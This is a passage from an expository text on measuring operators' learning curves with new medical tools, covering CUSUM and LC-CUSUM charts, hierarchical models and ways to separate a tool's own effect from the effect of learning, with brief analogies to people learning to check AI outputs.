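In the model, the third surgeon's learning ended at the 21st operation. The published estimates imply that a patient of average age faced a 41% risk of death at this surgeon's first operation, 26% at the tenth and 1.8% from the 21st onward. By the formula above, about four deaths were attributable to the surgeon's learning curve.

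These figures are much less certain than they look. The surgeon performed about 147 operations, and the 95% confidence interval for the plateau runs from 0.5% to 6.6%. The interval for the rate of learning just includes zero, which would mean no learning. The interval for the end of learning, 20 to 22 operations, is surely too narrow, because the two-phase model fitted only slightly better than a plain exponential curve, in which learning never stops.

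The second surgeon's estimated learning period was about 125 operations, but the estimate depended on where the fitting software started its search. If it started between 200 and 220, it stayed there. The surgeons explained that the third surgeon had joined the team around the second surgeon's 200th operation, and from then on the second surgeon took the higher-risk patients and left easier ones for the newcomer. The second surgeon's results got worse when the cases got harder. Experienced operators often take on harder cases, which can hide learning entirely. If practice halves an operator's odds of an incident but their new cases carry twice the odds, the learning curve is flat.

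The newcomer's curve has the opposite bias. A more experienced surgeon selected and supervised more than 50 of the third surgeon's cases, but only the first seven of the second surgeon's. The apparent sixfold difference in how long they took to learn is therefore weak evidence about their abilities. Risk adjustment is the usual remedy, but so many patient records were incomplete that the team could adjust only for age.

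The first surgeon stopped doing the operation for four years, lost some skill, and had to relearn part of it. The model could not reliably estimate learning over two short periods with a gap between them. A count of past cases is therefore an incomplete measure of experience, and Papachristofi and colleagues recommend also considering how long ago the operator gained it.

### Operators within institutions

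One surgeon's record is usually too short to fit a curve to, so researchers often pool several, but simple pooling distorts the curve's shape. Suppose one operator loses about 10% of their remaining extra risk with each case and another loses about 1%. Their average extra risk falls by about 5% per case at first. After 50 cases, the fast learner has almost no extra risk left, and the average falls by only about 1% per case. This slowing makes the average resemble a power law, even though both operators follow exponential curves. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) gives a mathematical proof that averaging can produce power laws this way.

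This effect misled psychologists for about two decades. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1981 review in which a power law fitted all 15 averaged datasets better than an exponential. When researchers reanalysed 17 datasets in 2000, fitting each person separately, the exponential fitted most people better. Evans and colleagues then added a delay, so that improvement could start slowly, speed up and slow down again. This delayed exponential fitted a clear majority of the tasks best. With a long enough delay, the extra risk might fall by 15% over ten cases, compared with 63% under an ordinary exponential, so a flat start does not prove that nobody is learning. However, these experiments measured how quickly people responded, not how often they caused harm.

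Hierarchical models pool data across operators but give each operator their own curve, assuming that the curves vary around a common average. An operator's estimate starts near that average and moves toward their own results as their record grows. For example, suppose the average incident rate is 5% and the model gives it the same weight as 40 cases with two incidents. An operator with one incident in ten cases has a raw rate of 10%, but the estimate is (1 + 2)/(10 + 40), or 6%. After 40 incidents in 400 cases, the raw rate is still 10% and the estimate is 9.5%.

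Institutions learn too. A hospital gets better at choosing patients, training assistants and caring for people after the operation, and new surgeons benefit from all of this. A hierarchical model can therefore include both the operator's experience and the institution's:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{case mix} + \text{institution} + \text{operator} + f(\text{operator's experience}) + g(\text{institution's experience})$$

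Govindarajulu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning curve estimation in medical devices and procedures*, tested two ways of fitting such models on simulated data for patients grouped by doctor and hospital. Mixed-effects models estimate how far each doctor and hospital departs from the average. Generalised estimating equations estimate only the average curve, while allowing for similarities among one doctor's results. Both methods recovered the learning effects well, but the estimating equations failed to reach a solution much less often. They suit a regulator who wants to know how hard a device is to learn, but a manager deciding which users need help needs the individual estimates from a mixed-effects model.

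Estimates of how long learning takes can differ greatly depending on whether experience is counted by hospital or by surgeon. *Institutional learning curve and factors of prolonged operation time* describes the first 117 robotic operations on the tail of the pancreas at one hospital. Judging by operating time, the hospital's initial learning phase lasted 18 cases, but one surgeon's lasted only five. To estimate both effects, a study needs operators who start at different times, because at a hospital with only one surgeon, the two case counts are identical.

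### How researchers usually study learning

Few studies use any of these models. In *Assessment of the learning curve in health technologies* (2000), Ramsay, Grant and colleagues reviewed the medical literature and found 272 studies that had formally assessed a learning curve. Of these, 95% were case series, which follow a run of patients with no comparison group, and only six used data from a randomised trial. Most of the studies (64%) covered a single operator or institution.

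In 44% of the studies, researchers presented a graph or a table with no statistical analysis. In 60%, they split the cases into groups by experience, usually halves or thirds, and compared the averages (some studies did both). Only 9% fitted a curve. A split into halves cannot show the shape of a curve or where it levels off, and it can easily miss learning altogether. The operator on the exponential curve above, whose true risk fell by two thirds, would have about 4.7 incidents in their first 50 cases and 2.8 in the next 50. Chance alone often produces a gap that large.

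Research methods seem to have improved only a little since then. *Learning curves in orthopedic and trauma surgery* (Bouché, Falkenrodt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 216 studies published up to 2024. Of these, 148 were retrospective and 176 were single-centre studies. The most common method, used in 75 studies, was still to compare a surgeon's first cases with later ones. CUSUM charts appeared in 46 studies, compared with six in Ramsay's review, although the two reviews cover different fields. Bouché and colleagues found no method for testing whether one learning curve differs from another.

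### Experience and cancer recurrence

*The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Bianco et al., 2007) is one of the strongest studies of surgical learning. It followed 7,765 men who had their prostates removed by one of 72 surgeons at four American centres, and counted how many of these operations each man's surgeon had done before. After adjustment for the severity of the cancer, the risk of recurrence within five years was 17.9% if the surgeon had done 10 and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250, a difference of 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 10.1). The learning curve began to level off at about 250 operations.

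The difference of 7.2 percentage points amounts to one extra recurrence for every 14 patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, the researchers' own hospital, wrongly stated in its announcement *Outcome of Prostate Cancer Surgery Depends on the Experience of the Surgeon* that cancer returned in one in 14 of inexperienced surgeons' patients, when it returned in more than one in six.

A curve like this could appear even if no surgeon ever improved. If half the operators in a group always have incidents in 10% of cases and the other half in 4%, the group's rate falls from 7% to 4% when the weaker half give up after 50 cases. In *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill*, Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013) found evidence that work does shift towards better doctors. The number of births new obstetricians handled depended increasingly on the quality of their results. The obstetricians'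 complication rates also fell steadily with practice, but first-year performance explained most of the later variation between them.

The prostate researchers checked for this by repeating the analysis with only those surgeons who had completed at least 100 operations, and the finding held (Vickers and Cronin, 2010, *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve*). Surgeons with the same level of experience still differed from one another. Those without specialist fellowship training started with recurrence rates similar to those who had it but then failed to improve, which suggests that practice alone does not guarantee learning.

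A second study, *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Savage and colleagues, 2009), covered 4,702 patients whom 29 surgeons treated with keyhole surgery for the same cancer. The risk of recurrence was 17% when the surgeon had done 10 previous keyhole operations, 16% at 250 and 9% at 750. The improvement was even larger among the five surgeons who had done at least 250, so weaker surgeons dropping out could not explain it.

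Surgeons who had previously done the open operation got worse results with keyhole surgery than surgeons who had started with it. After 100 keyhole operations, their patients' risk was 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for the other group. The researchers suggest that the anatomy looks subtly different through the camera, so the surgeons were misled by old habits. Skill with an old way of working may likewise be a poor predictor of how well someone will use an AI tool.

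The keyhole result also depended on which other variables were in the model. The effect of experience was no longer statistically significant when the team added the year of treatment, but it became significant again once they also adjusted for previous open surgery. Experience increases over time, so the effects of anything else that changes over the years can look like learning.

Even the plateau seems to reflect the patients' disease as well as the surgeons' skill. The keyhole paper cites the team's earlier finding that, among patients whose cancer was confined to the prostate, recurrences after open surgery approached zero for surgeons with 1,500 or more operations. The levelling off at 250 operations among all patients seems to have come from cancers that had already spread, which better surgery could not have cured.

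### Measures that need not track harm

Cancer recurrence takes years to measure, so most studies use something quicker. Studies of prostate surgery often use the positive margin, meaning cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue. In *The learning curve for surgical margins after open radical prostatectomy* (2010), Vickers, Bianco and colleagues found that the risk of a positive margin fell from 40% after 10 operations to 25% after 250. But a surgeon's margin rate only weakly predicted their recurrence rate. When the team compared surgeons in pairs, the one with the better margin rate also had the better recurrence rate 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

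Operating time is an even weaker measure. Papachristofi and colleagues point out that a faster operation may carry a higher risk of complications, and that a slow one may reflect an inexperienced theatre team. The equivalent for an AI tool is the time a user spends checking each output, which falls if the user learns where to look or stops checking.

Different measures also level off at different points. In *Learning curve of distal transradial access for coronary intervention*, one doctor's success rate at reaching the heart's arteries through the hand levelled off after about 75 cases, but speed kept improving until about 100. Complications can be too rare to show whether operators improve with practice. *Robotic cholecystectomy during surgical training* reports on 441 gallbladder removals at a teaching hospital, where five of the six complications occurred in the learning phase. But that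 phase contained 80% of the patients, so we would expect about five there even if experience made no difference.

Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CUSUM learning curves*, list the CUSUM of operating time among the most common ways of assessing surgeons' learning. The researchers, who work for a maker of surgical robots, tested the method's limits by charting surgeons over their first 50 cases and then over their first 100. Such a chart usually adds up how far each operation's time is above or below the average for the whole series. The total peaks when the surgeon starts to beat that average, and researchers often take the peak as a turning point in learning. But the average, and so the peak, depends on how many cases they include. Suppose a surgeon's time falls exponentially from 200 minutes towards 100, at a rate of 0.05 per case. Over 50 cases, the average is about 137 minutes and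 the peak comes at about case 20. Over 100 cases, the average is about 120 minutes and the peak comes at about case 32, although the surgeon learned at the same speed.

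## Deciding when an operator is competent

An organisation has to decide who can use a new tool without supervision. An ordinary CUSUM is little help with this, because it starts from the assumption that the operator's results are acceptable and signals only when there is enough evidence that they are not. After three cases, neither a beginner nor an expert is likely to have triggered a signal. *A method for monitoring a process* (Biau and Porcher, 2010) reversed the assumption. In its learning-curve CUSUM (LC-CUSUM), the null hypothesis is that the operator is not yet competent, so a signal means there is enough evidence that they are.

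### Scoring successes and failures

The organisation chooses an adequate failure rate, $p_0$, and a tolerance, $\delta$, which is how far an operator's failure rate can exceed $p_0$ before it matters. The chart then keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero, as an ordinary CUSUM does.

Verhaeghe, El Hachem and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals*, give the scores as

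$$W = \log\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_0-\delta} \ \text{ after a success}, \qquad W = \log\frac{p_0}{p_0+\delta} \ \text{ after a failure}$$

These are again log-likelihood ratios, but successes now raise the total and failures lower it. The floor keeps early failures from counting against an operator who has since improved.

*HipSim* (Rölfing, Jensen and Paltved, 2020) used the test with 32 first-year orthopaedic residents in Denmark, who practised repairing broken hips on a virtual reality simulator. The repair involves placing a wire in the bone to guide a large screw. An attempt counted as a failure if, for example, the trainee needed more than three tries to place the wire or broke through the surface of the bone. *HipSim* set the adequate failure rate at 10% and the tolerance at 5%, so a success scored log(0.90/0.85), or +0.057, and a failure scored log(0.10/0.15), or −0.405. The limit was 0.74.

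Thirteen successes in a row raise the total from zero to the limit, and one failure cancels about seven successes. Rölfing's team therefore simplified the scores to +1 and −7, with a limit of 13. A trainee who fails after 12 straight successes drops to 5 and needs eight more successes to reach the limit. Because the total can't fall below zero, a failure right after a first success takes away only one point.

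The residents had to pass three levels: placing the wire in the same patient each time, placing it in different patients, and doing the whole procedure. They had up to 50 attempts at each level, and 14 of the 32 passed all three.

### What a pass is worth

According to Rölfing and colleagues, a trainee whose performance is adequate has a 91% chance of passing within 50 procedures, and one whose performance is inadequate has a 12% chance. They do not give the failure rate that counts as inadequate. The obvious guess is 15%, the edge of the tolerance, but that cannot be right. A trainee who fails 15% of the time already has a 12% chance of succeeding in the first 13 attempts, and then has 37 more. Applying the simplified scores to trainees with a constant failure rate gives these results:

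| True failure rate | Chance of passing within 50 procedures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 15% | 70% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 30% | 12% |

So the 12% figure fits a trainee who fails three times in ten. Most trainees at the edge of the tolerance will pass.

The reason is the low limit. A total of 0.74 means that the recent results are only about twice as probable at a 10% failure rate as at 15%. The limit of 2.9 in the earlier example of patient deaths required a ratio of 18. Thirteen straight successes are much better evidence against a 30% failure rate, because they are 26 times as probable at 10%. A test that passes 90% of trainees with a 10% failure rate and only 5% of those with a 15% rate would need nearly 400 procedures.

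Anyone relying on a pass also needs some idea of how many trainees were competent to begin with. Suppose that 50 of 100 trainees are competent and fail 10% of the time, while the other 50 fail 30% of the time. About 46 of the first group and six of the second will pass, so nearly nine in ten passes will go to competent trainees. If only ten of the 100 are competent, about nine of them will pass along with 11 of the others, and more than half of the passes will go to trainees who are not competent.

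The error rates also depend on the cap of 50 attempts. With 200 attempts at one level, a trainee who never gets better than a 30% failure rate has nearly an even chance of eventually passing. But a late pass may reflect real skill. Rölfing's team let one resident continue beyond the cap. The resident took 239 simulations to complete the three levels and later received excellent ratings for operations on patients. The team therefore warns against using the results to judge who could become a competent surgeon. They did find that 13 of the 14 residents who passed were still in orthopaedics at least two years later, compared with nine of the 18 who failed. The difference may reflect motivation more than skill, since some of those who left the specialty had not come back for the second day of training.

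Despite its weaknesses, the test is stricter than common practice. Rölfing and colleagues report that Scandinavian residents often operate with little or no supervision after three to five successful procedures. Someone who fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding in all of their first three attempts and a 17% chance of succeeding in all of their first five. In the simulator, even residents with 12 successes in a row sometimes made a critical mistake on the next attempt.

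A simpler alternative is to pass anyone whose failure rate over their most recent attempts is low enough. *Assessing two learning curve methods for detecting when a trainee becomes proficient* (Moulis, Duflos and Debourdeau, 2024) compared this rule with the LC-CUSUM in simulations. The simpler rule usually had to include a large number of attempts to match the LC-CUSUM's error rates, so it could keep people in training after they had become competent.

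### Choosing the standard

The result also depends on the chosen failure rates, which often have no accepted value. Campbell, Hecker and colleagues (2014), in *Student Attainment of Proficiency in a Clinical Skill*, had six students with no experience each make 60 attempts to place an intravenous catheter in a model of a dog's leg. With an acceptable failure rate of 10% and an unacceptable rate of 25%, three students passed, after 26, 32 and 48 attempts. With rates of 25% and 50%, five passed on the same set of attempts. Even the best student failed ten times in 60, or 17%, well above the stricter acceptable rate of 10%. A student can still pass with that record because the chart responds to a good recent run, not to the overall average.

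Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Waldstein, Bouché and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning*, applied the test to a judgement task. A medical student and a senior resident looked at X-rays of 120 patients and chose the size of each patient's artificial hip socket. After each choice, they saw the size an experienced surgeon had planned. A choice more than one size away from the surgeon's counted as a failure.

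The resident passed after 66 attempts and the student after 94 when judged against the surgeon's plan. Judged against the socket that the surgeon actually implanted, the resident needed 103 attempts and the student never passed. The trainees had never seen X-rays taken after the operations, so they were learning to predict the surgeon's plan, which was more than one size out in 6% of cases. People who learn to check AI outputs could likewise learn to predict a colleague's opinion, including its errors, if that opinion is their only feedback.

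### Monitoring after a pass

Once an operator has passed, evaluators can switch to an ordinary CUSUM, which assumes the operator is competent, because there is now some evidence for that assumption. Waldstein's team did this with both trainees. They set the new chart to have a 96% chance of signalling within 120 attempts if the failure rate rose to 30%, and a 6% chance if it stayed at the acceptable 15%. The chart did not signal for either trainee.

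The second chart is needed because some people pass by luck and because early improvement may not last. *Risk-Adjusted learning curve assessment using comparative probability metrics* (Ahmadi Nadi, Steiner and Stevens, 2025) analysed the times of 250 bowel operations at an American hospital. At several points before the 100th operation, the team seemed to have reached the standard, but then its times got worse again. The paper recommends continuing to monitor for some time after the first positive result.

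Verhaeghe and colleagues used both charts at a French fertility clinic, where doctors collect eggs from patients' ovaries with a needle. Four of the seven residents passed the LC-CUSUM, after 46 to 82 ovaries. The other three, whose placements were short or interrupted, did not. The team monitored the five senior doctors with an ordinary CUSUM, and three of them crossed its limit at least once. The team still concluded that the seniors' performance had remained adequate. But it had put the risk of a false alarm at only 1.7%, so either some seniors did perform poorly for a time or the true risk was much higher.

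The clinic also gave residents the simpler cases at first. The usual LC-CUSUM scores ignore difficulty, so someone can pass after a run of easy cases when they would not have passed on a normal mix. Making the scores depend on each case's prior risk, as in an RA-CUSUM, addresses this.

### Finding out why a learner fails

An operator may fail the test because of the tool. If a tool is so poor that 30% of procedures fail even in expert hands, 88% of experts will fail the hip simulator's test. To tell whether the operator or the tool is at fault, an organisation has to record more than success or failure.

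Campbell's team recorded the step at which each failed attempt went wrong. Of 143 failures, six came when the student pierced the skin, 57 while getting the needle into the vein, and 80 while sliding the catheter off the needle. One student failed three times at getting into the vein and 29 times at sliding the catheter off, while another failed 17 times at the vein and four times at the catheter. These two students need different practice, which the LC-CUSUM alone would not have shown. If nearly everyone had failed at the same step, there would have been reason to suspect the catheter's design.

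### The peak that moves

The LC-CUSUM compares operators with a fixed standard, whereas the CUSUM of operating time described earlier compares them with their own average. Some researchers nevertheless treat the peak of the operating-time CUSUM as proof of competence. *Holder-free single-port laparoscopic appendectomy as solo surgery and learning curve analysis*, a 2025 study of 100 appendix removals, states that a surgeon who has reached the turning point has mastered the technique.

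Lin and colleagues found that the peak came much later when they charted 100 cases instead of 50. They divided 1,486 surgeons who had used a robot to repair hernias into four groups, based on how quickly each surgeon completed their first 20 cases. The groups' peaks fell between cases 14 and 20 on the shorter charts and between cases 29 and 39 on the longer ones. The peaks also came later for the other two operations the team examined.

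The peak moves because a longer series lowers the average, as in the earlier example. The chart will also show a peak whether or not learning has ended. Differences from an average always add up to zero, so the line must end at zero. If a surgeon is getting faster, the early operations raise the line and the later ones bring it back down.

If a surgeon's first operation takes 200 minutes and each later one takes exactly one minute less, the average over 50 operations is 175.5 minutes and the peak comes at case 25. Over 100 operations, the average is 150.5 minutes and the peak comes at case 50. The surgeon improves at the same rate throughout, so nothing distinctive happens at either peak.

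The chart also doesn't show how good the surgeon is. Rakovich, Woodall and Steiner (2022), in *Comment on the CUSUM surgical learning curve analysis in Dimitrovska et al*, point out that adding 30 minutes to every operation would leave the chart unchanged, because the average would rise by 30 minutes too. They recommend fitting a statistical model to the operation times themselves.

Taking the turning points literally can lead to odd conclusions. Among Lin's surgeons who removed cancerous wombs, the group with the fastest start matched its 50-case average time in its first operation, yet on the chart its learning ended at case 19, or at case 47 if the chart covered 100 cases. *Starting up a cementless Oxford medial unicompartmental knee arthroplasty practice*, a 2026 study of 200 partial knee replacements, used two turning points to divide the series into learning, proficiency and mastery,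 with a slight increase in operating time marking the start of mastery.

Lin's team works for the robot maker Intuitive Surgical, which supplied the data and might benefit if hospitals stopped believing published estimates that its robots take a long time to learn. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and Rakovich and colleagues independently made the same criticism.

### Faster operations without fewer complications

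A fixed outside target avoids the moving peak, but what the target measures still matters. *Assessing the learning curve of robot-assisted total mesorectal excision* (Burghgraef, Sikkenk and colleagues, 2023) studied 531 patients who had robotic surgery for rectal cancer at four Dutch hospitals. The seven surgeons were new to the robot, but each had done more than 200 similar keyhole operations and more than 100 open ones. The robot's manufacturer led their training, which included supervision of the first five operations.

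The researchers tracked operating time with an LC-CUSUM, which signalled when a surgeon seemed to be finishing more than 80% of operations within 200 minutes. The five surgeons with enough data reached this point after 12, 12, 21, 32 and 35 operations. The researchers tracked complications with RA-CUSUM charts, using limits based on published rates, such as 15% for major complications after surgery. None of the seven surgeons crossed a limit.

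The five surgeons' operations became faster, but this was no sign that patients were doing better. The median time fell from 221 minutes before the LC-CUSUM signal to 178 afterwards, while the share of patients with any surgical complication within 30 days of the operation rose from 21% to 37%. The odds of a complication were still 2.4 times as high after adjustment for differences between the patients. Burghgraef and colleagues suggest that the surgeons may have taken on harder cases later in ways the adjustment missed, or that the hospitals had recorded minor complications poorly.

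The study does not prove that the learning period was harmless. Complications during surgery occurred in 7 of 112 patients (6.3%) before the signal and 14 of 362 (3.9%) afterwards. The difference could easily be chance, but there were too few events to rule out a real learning effect. These surgeons also already knew the operation, and the robot let them do it from the same direction as before.

Burghgraef and colleagues contrast this with a newer technique in which surgeons approach the rectum from below, a route unfamiliar to most of them. In three studies of that technique that used limits from the published literature, complication rates were too high until somewhere between the 25th and 55th case.

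## Estimating the tool effect and the learning effect together

A limit taken from published complication rates can show that beginners are having too many incidents with a new tool, but not how many they will still have after they have learned it. The number of incidents that remain after learning matters more for deciding whether to keep the tool. Estimating that number requires a single model that covers both the old and new tools and both beginners and experienced users.

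### One equation for both effects

The usual choice adds a term for the tool to the earlier regression for operators within institutions. Leaving out the institution's experience for simplicity, the log odds of an incident are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{case risk} + \beta\,T + f(n) + \text{operator} + \text{institution}$$

Case risk is the log odds from a prior risk score. $T$ is 1 if the operator used the new tool and 0 if they used the old one. The learning curve, $f(n)$, now depends on $n$, the operator's experience with that particular tool, and falls to zero at the plateau.

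The tool effect, expressed as an odds ratio, is therefore $e^{\beta}$, and the learning effect after $n$ uses is $e^{f(n)}$. Analysts usually set $f$ to zero for the old tool because they assume everyone learned it long ago.

Suppose that all the cases are equally hard and the incident rates are as follows:

| | Incident rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 2% | 0.0204 |
| New tool, first 20 uses | 6% | 0.0638 |
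| New tool, after 100 uses | 4% | 0.0417 |

Beginners on the new tool have 3.13 times the odds of an incident that users of the old tool have. Experienced users of the new tool have 2.04 times the odds of users of the old tool, which is the tool effect. Beginners on the new tool have 1.53 times the odds of experienced users, which is the learning effect. The overall ratio is the product of these two, so on the log scale the effects add (0.71 + 0.43 = 1.14). Training could remove the learning effect, but these users would still have about twice the odds of an incident that they had with the old tool.

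In percentage points, the two effects look equal, at two points each. The choice of scale matters more for hard cases. For a case with a 20% risk under the old tool, the model predicts 34% for an experienced user of the new one and 44% for a beginner, so inexperience adds ten points instead of two. This follows from assuming that inexperience multiplies the odds by the same factor in every case. If beginners struggle mainly with hard cases, or mainly with easy ones that they rush, the model needs an extra term for that.

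The estimates also need a lot of data. With 1,000 uses in each row of the table (such as the first 20 uses of 50 operators), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.5 for the tool effect and from just above 1 to 2.3 for the learning effect. With 200 uses in each row, the interval for the learning effect would run from 0.6 to 3.8, so the organisation could not tell whether its users had got better or worse. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every use as independent, and repeated uses by the same person are not.

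### What ends up in each term

The tool effect includes any problem that practice doesn't fix, even one caused by the operators. In *Simulating complex patient populations with hierarchical learning effects*, Davis, Ssemaganda and colleagues (2023) describe the launch of the Cypher, a drug-coated stent that holds open the arteries of the heart. Reports of blood clots and deaths raised doubts about its safety. An investigation found that some doctors were not following the label. The FDA reminded doctors to follow the recommendations on stent size and use, and did not recall the stent.

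In the joint model, misuse like this counts as a learning effect only if it fades with use. If doctors had kept choosing the wrong size, $\beta$ would have been higher and the stent itself would have looked dangerous. Errors in an AI tool's output that its users never learn to catch would also raise $\beta$. That estimate would be correct, because the tool does lead to more incidents among experienced users, but someone would still have to look at the incidents to find out why.

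The case risk term has to account for differences between the cases that beginners and experienced operators get. In the earlier examples from surgery, beginners got the easier cases, but they can also get the harder ones. The American College of Cardiology's *CathPCI Registry* (2024), on doctors who open blocked heart arteries, notes that those early in their careers may spend more time on call and so treat more urgent cases, and that colleagues may pass high-risk patients to them. Without risk adjustment, these harder cases would exaggerate the learning effect.

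*Anatomical Risk Factors for Technical Failure of the Perclose Vascular Closure Device* (Jinno, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found a strong bias in the opposite direction. The device stitches up the hole left in the artery at the top of the leg after doctors have passed instruments through it. Twenty surgeons at a Japanese hospital used it on 485 limbs, and it failed in 10.7%. The odds of failure were 6.5 times as high for surgeons who had used the device more than ten times as for those who had used it less. But the experienced surgeons worked with larger holes, and 10.6% of their procedures were emergencies, compared with 2.3% of the beginners'.

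Adjusting for these differences, as well as for device version and year, lowered the odds ratio only to 4.3. The team attributed the rest to unrecorded difficulties, which seems more likely than practice quadrupling the odds of failure. Chance may also have contributed, because the published percentages imply that the beginners had only about two failures in just under 90 limbs. One or two more would have greatly reduced the ratio. Whatever the cause, a model fitted to these records would estimate a learning effect below 1. Using the experienced surgeons' results as the plateau would then make the device look worse than it was.

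The choice of formula for $f$ also affects the tool effect. Papachristofi and colleagues list a straight line and a logarithm as candidates, but neither levels off, so the tool effect is undefined until someone chooses a level of experience at which to measure it. The exponential and the power law avoid this problem, but they gave one surgeon the different plateaus mentioned earlier, 6.7% and practically zero. If the old operation had a 5% risk, the tool effect for that surgeon would be an odds ratio of about 1.4 with the first plateau and close to zero with the second.

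### When experience and calendar time move together

The joint model fails completely if everyone starts using the new tool on the same day, drops the old one, and uses the new one equally often. Suppose that each use lowers an operator's log odds of an incident by $\gamma$, and that the log odds also change by $\delta$ a week for unrelated reasons, such as easier cases or an improvement in the tool. After $t$ weeks at $k$ uses a week, every operator has $n = kt$ uses behind them, so

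$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{constant} - \gamma n + \delta t = \text{constant} + (\delta - \gamma k)\,t$$

The records are enough to estimate the sum in brackets but not its parts. If operators use the tool ten times a week and their log odds fall by 0.05 a week, they may be learning at 0.005 per use while the tool stays the same. They may also be learning nothing while the tool improves by 0.05 a week, or learning at 0.01 per use while the tool gets worse by 0.05 a week. All three explanations predict the same incidents in every week, so they can't be distinguished with a larger sample or a better method.

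A bend in the incident trend can help separate learning from outside changes, but only under an assumption about how those changes happen. If incidents fall steeply and then level off, an analyst who assumes that outside changes are always gradual will attribute the bend to learning. But a single software update in the fourth week could produce a similar bend.

*Comparison of the Technical Success of Obtura and StarClose Systems* (Kat and Setayeshi, 2026) provides a recent example of this problem. It used a Turkish hospital's records to compare two devices for closing the leg artery after procedures on the brain's blood vessels. The hospital used StarClose from 2022 to 2024 and Obtura in 2025, with no overlap. Bleeding stopped within two minutes in 52.9% of StarClose patients and 70.4% of Obtura patients, an odds ratio of 2.11 in Obtura's favour. The odds ratio was 1.99 after adjusting for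 patients' characteristics and 1.55 after matching similar patients, with confidence intervals that included 1, or no difference.

Neither step could solve the main problem, because no patient from 2025 had received StarClose. Success with StarClose had risen from 44% in 2022 to 56% in the next two years. The adjusted trend was an odds ratio of 1.45 a year, which, if it had continued, would have produced an odds ratio of about 2.0 between the two periods even without a change of device. The trend is very uncertain because it comes from 68 patients, but it could account for the entire result. Kat and Setayeshi say that device and period effects cannot be separated. Their result also depended on the definition of success. When they allowed seven minutes instead of two, StarClose did slightly better, with 76% success against 71%.

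Other researchers are less careful. *Femoral vessel cannulation strategies in minimally invasive cardiac surgery* reports that device failures needing open surgery fell from 11.7% of patients in 2020 and 2021 to 2.9% in 2022 and 2023, and treats this as a sign of a steep learning curve. That may well be right, but because the comparison is between two periods, any other change the team made around the start of 2022 could also explain the drop.

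### What breaks the tie

If operators start at different times, an analyst can compare a beginner with an experienced user in the same week, so changes over calendar time cannot explain the difference between them. This comparison assumes that late starters are otherwise like early ones, but early adopters are often keener or more skilled. Giving each operator an unrestricted term in the model does not solve this, because it removes the comparison between operators, and each operator's experience still increases with calendar time. Operators who have already reached their plateau are useful because any further change in their results must come from something other than learning.

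A reference tool helps in a similar way. Suppose that the log odds of an incident fall by 0.05 a week with the new tool and by 0.02 a week with the old one, which everybody mastered years ago. The 0.02 presumably reflects changes that affected both tools, such as easier cases, and subtracting it leaves 0.03 a week for learning. The subtraction would not remove the effect of a change to the new tool alone, such as a revision by its manufacturer.

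Differences in how often people use the tool can also separate the two effects, even if everyone starts at the same time. Suppose heavy users use the tool 20 times a week and their log odds fall by 0.10 a week, while light users use it five times a week and theirs fall by 0.04. The heavy users' log odds fall by an extra 0.06 with 15 extra uses, or 0.004 per use. Learning then accounts for 0.08 of the heavy users' weekly improvement and 0.02 of the light users', and calendar time accounts for the remaining 0.02 in both groups.

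This calculation assumes that everyone learns the same amount from each use, which may be false. Resnic, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying the learning curve*, examined 107,710 procedures with the StarClose device in a US national registry and found that institutions with higher annual volume learned more slowly. If heavy users learn less from each use than light users, the calculation will understate learning and attribute the difference to calendar time.

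All of these comparisons need an accurate count of each operator's experience. The protocol *Balloon pressure monitoring for radial artery hemostasis after transradial coronary procedures* will count the first 50 patients who receive a new device as early experience, whichever doctor treats them. The cutoff is 50 because pilot data suggested that a doctor needs about that many procedures to become proficient. But if five doctors share the first 50 patients equally, each will have done only ten procedures when the "established" period begins. The protocol acknowledges that this may mix doctors at different points on their learning curves, and includes a plan to repeat the analysis with only the two busiest doctors.

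Experience may also be specific to one version of a tool. *Variety and Experience*, a study of hip replacements, found that even experienced surgeons could take at least 32.4% longer the first time they used certain versions of a device. It also describes a common gap in such records, which may omit surgeons' use of a version before data collection began. A surgeon with 100 unrecorded uses is then counted as a beginner with excellent results, which makes the learning effect look smaller than it is. The study corrects for this by simulating the missing histories.

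An organisation that cannot separate the two effects using its own records can use an estimate of the learning effect from elsewhere. *Critical Review of European Health-Economic Guidelines for the Health Technology Assessment* describes a proposal by Varabyova and colleagues to use data on a device's learning curve as a Bayesian prior, a starting estimate that is revised as new data arrive. In the earlier example, an organisation with records of only the first 20 uses would know just the combined odds ratio of 3.13. If other organisations had found a learning effect of 1.53 for the same tool, dividing 3.13 by 1.53 would give a tool effect of about 2.04. This estimate becomes less reliable the more the two groups of users differ.

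Researchers can also avoid the problem by waiting. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* recommends that, ideally, trials of complicated devices should start after every operator has reached the plateau. The trial then measures the tool effect directly, but it cannot measure the harm that occurred while the operators were learning, and many organisations may already have adopted the device before the trial starts.

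### A baseline that allows for inexperience

To use a fitted learning curve as the baseline for an RA-CUSUM, the analyst enters the case's risk and the operator's experience into the joint model before each use. The expected risk the model returns replaces $p$ in the chart's scoring formula.

Suppose beginners have six incidents in 100 uses, and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds ($R = 2$). As before, each incident adds 0.693 and each use deducts an amount that depends on its expected risk. Ignoring the chart's floor at zero, the scores add up to $6 \times 0.693 - 100 \times 0.0198 = +2.2$ against the old tool's 2% risk. Against a 6% baseline, the joint model's estimate for beginners with this tool, they add up to $6 \times 0.693 - 100 \times 0.0583 = -1.7$.

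The same six incidents take the first chart most of the way to an alarm but are unremarkable on the second. The second chart is the right one for deciding whether these beginners need more help than beginners usually do, but it can't be used to judge the tool, because its 6% baseline already includes the tool effect. If the tool had been bad enough to cause incidents in 12% of beginners' uses, a curve fitted to those results would have made 12% the baseline, and the chart would have been no closer to an alarm.

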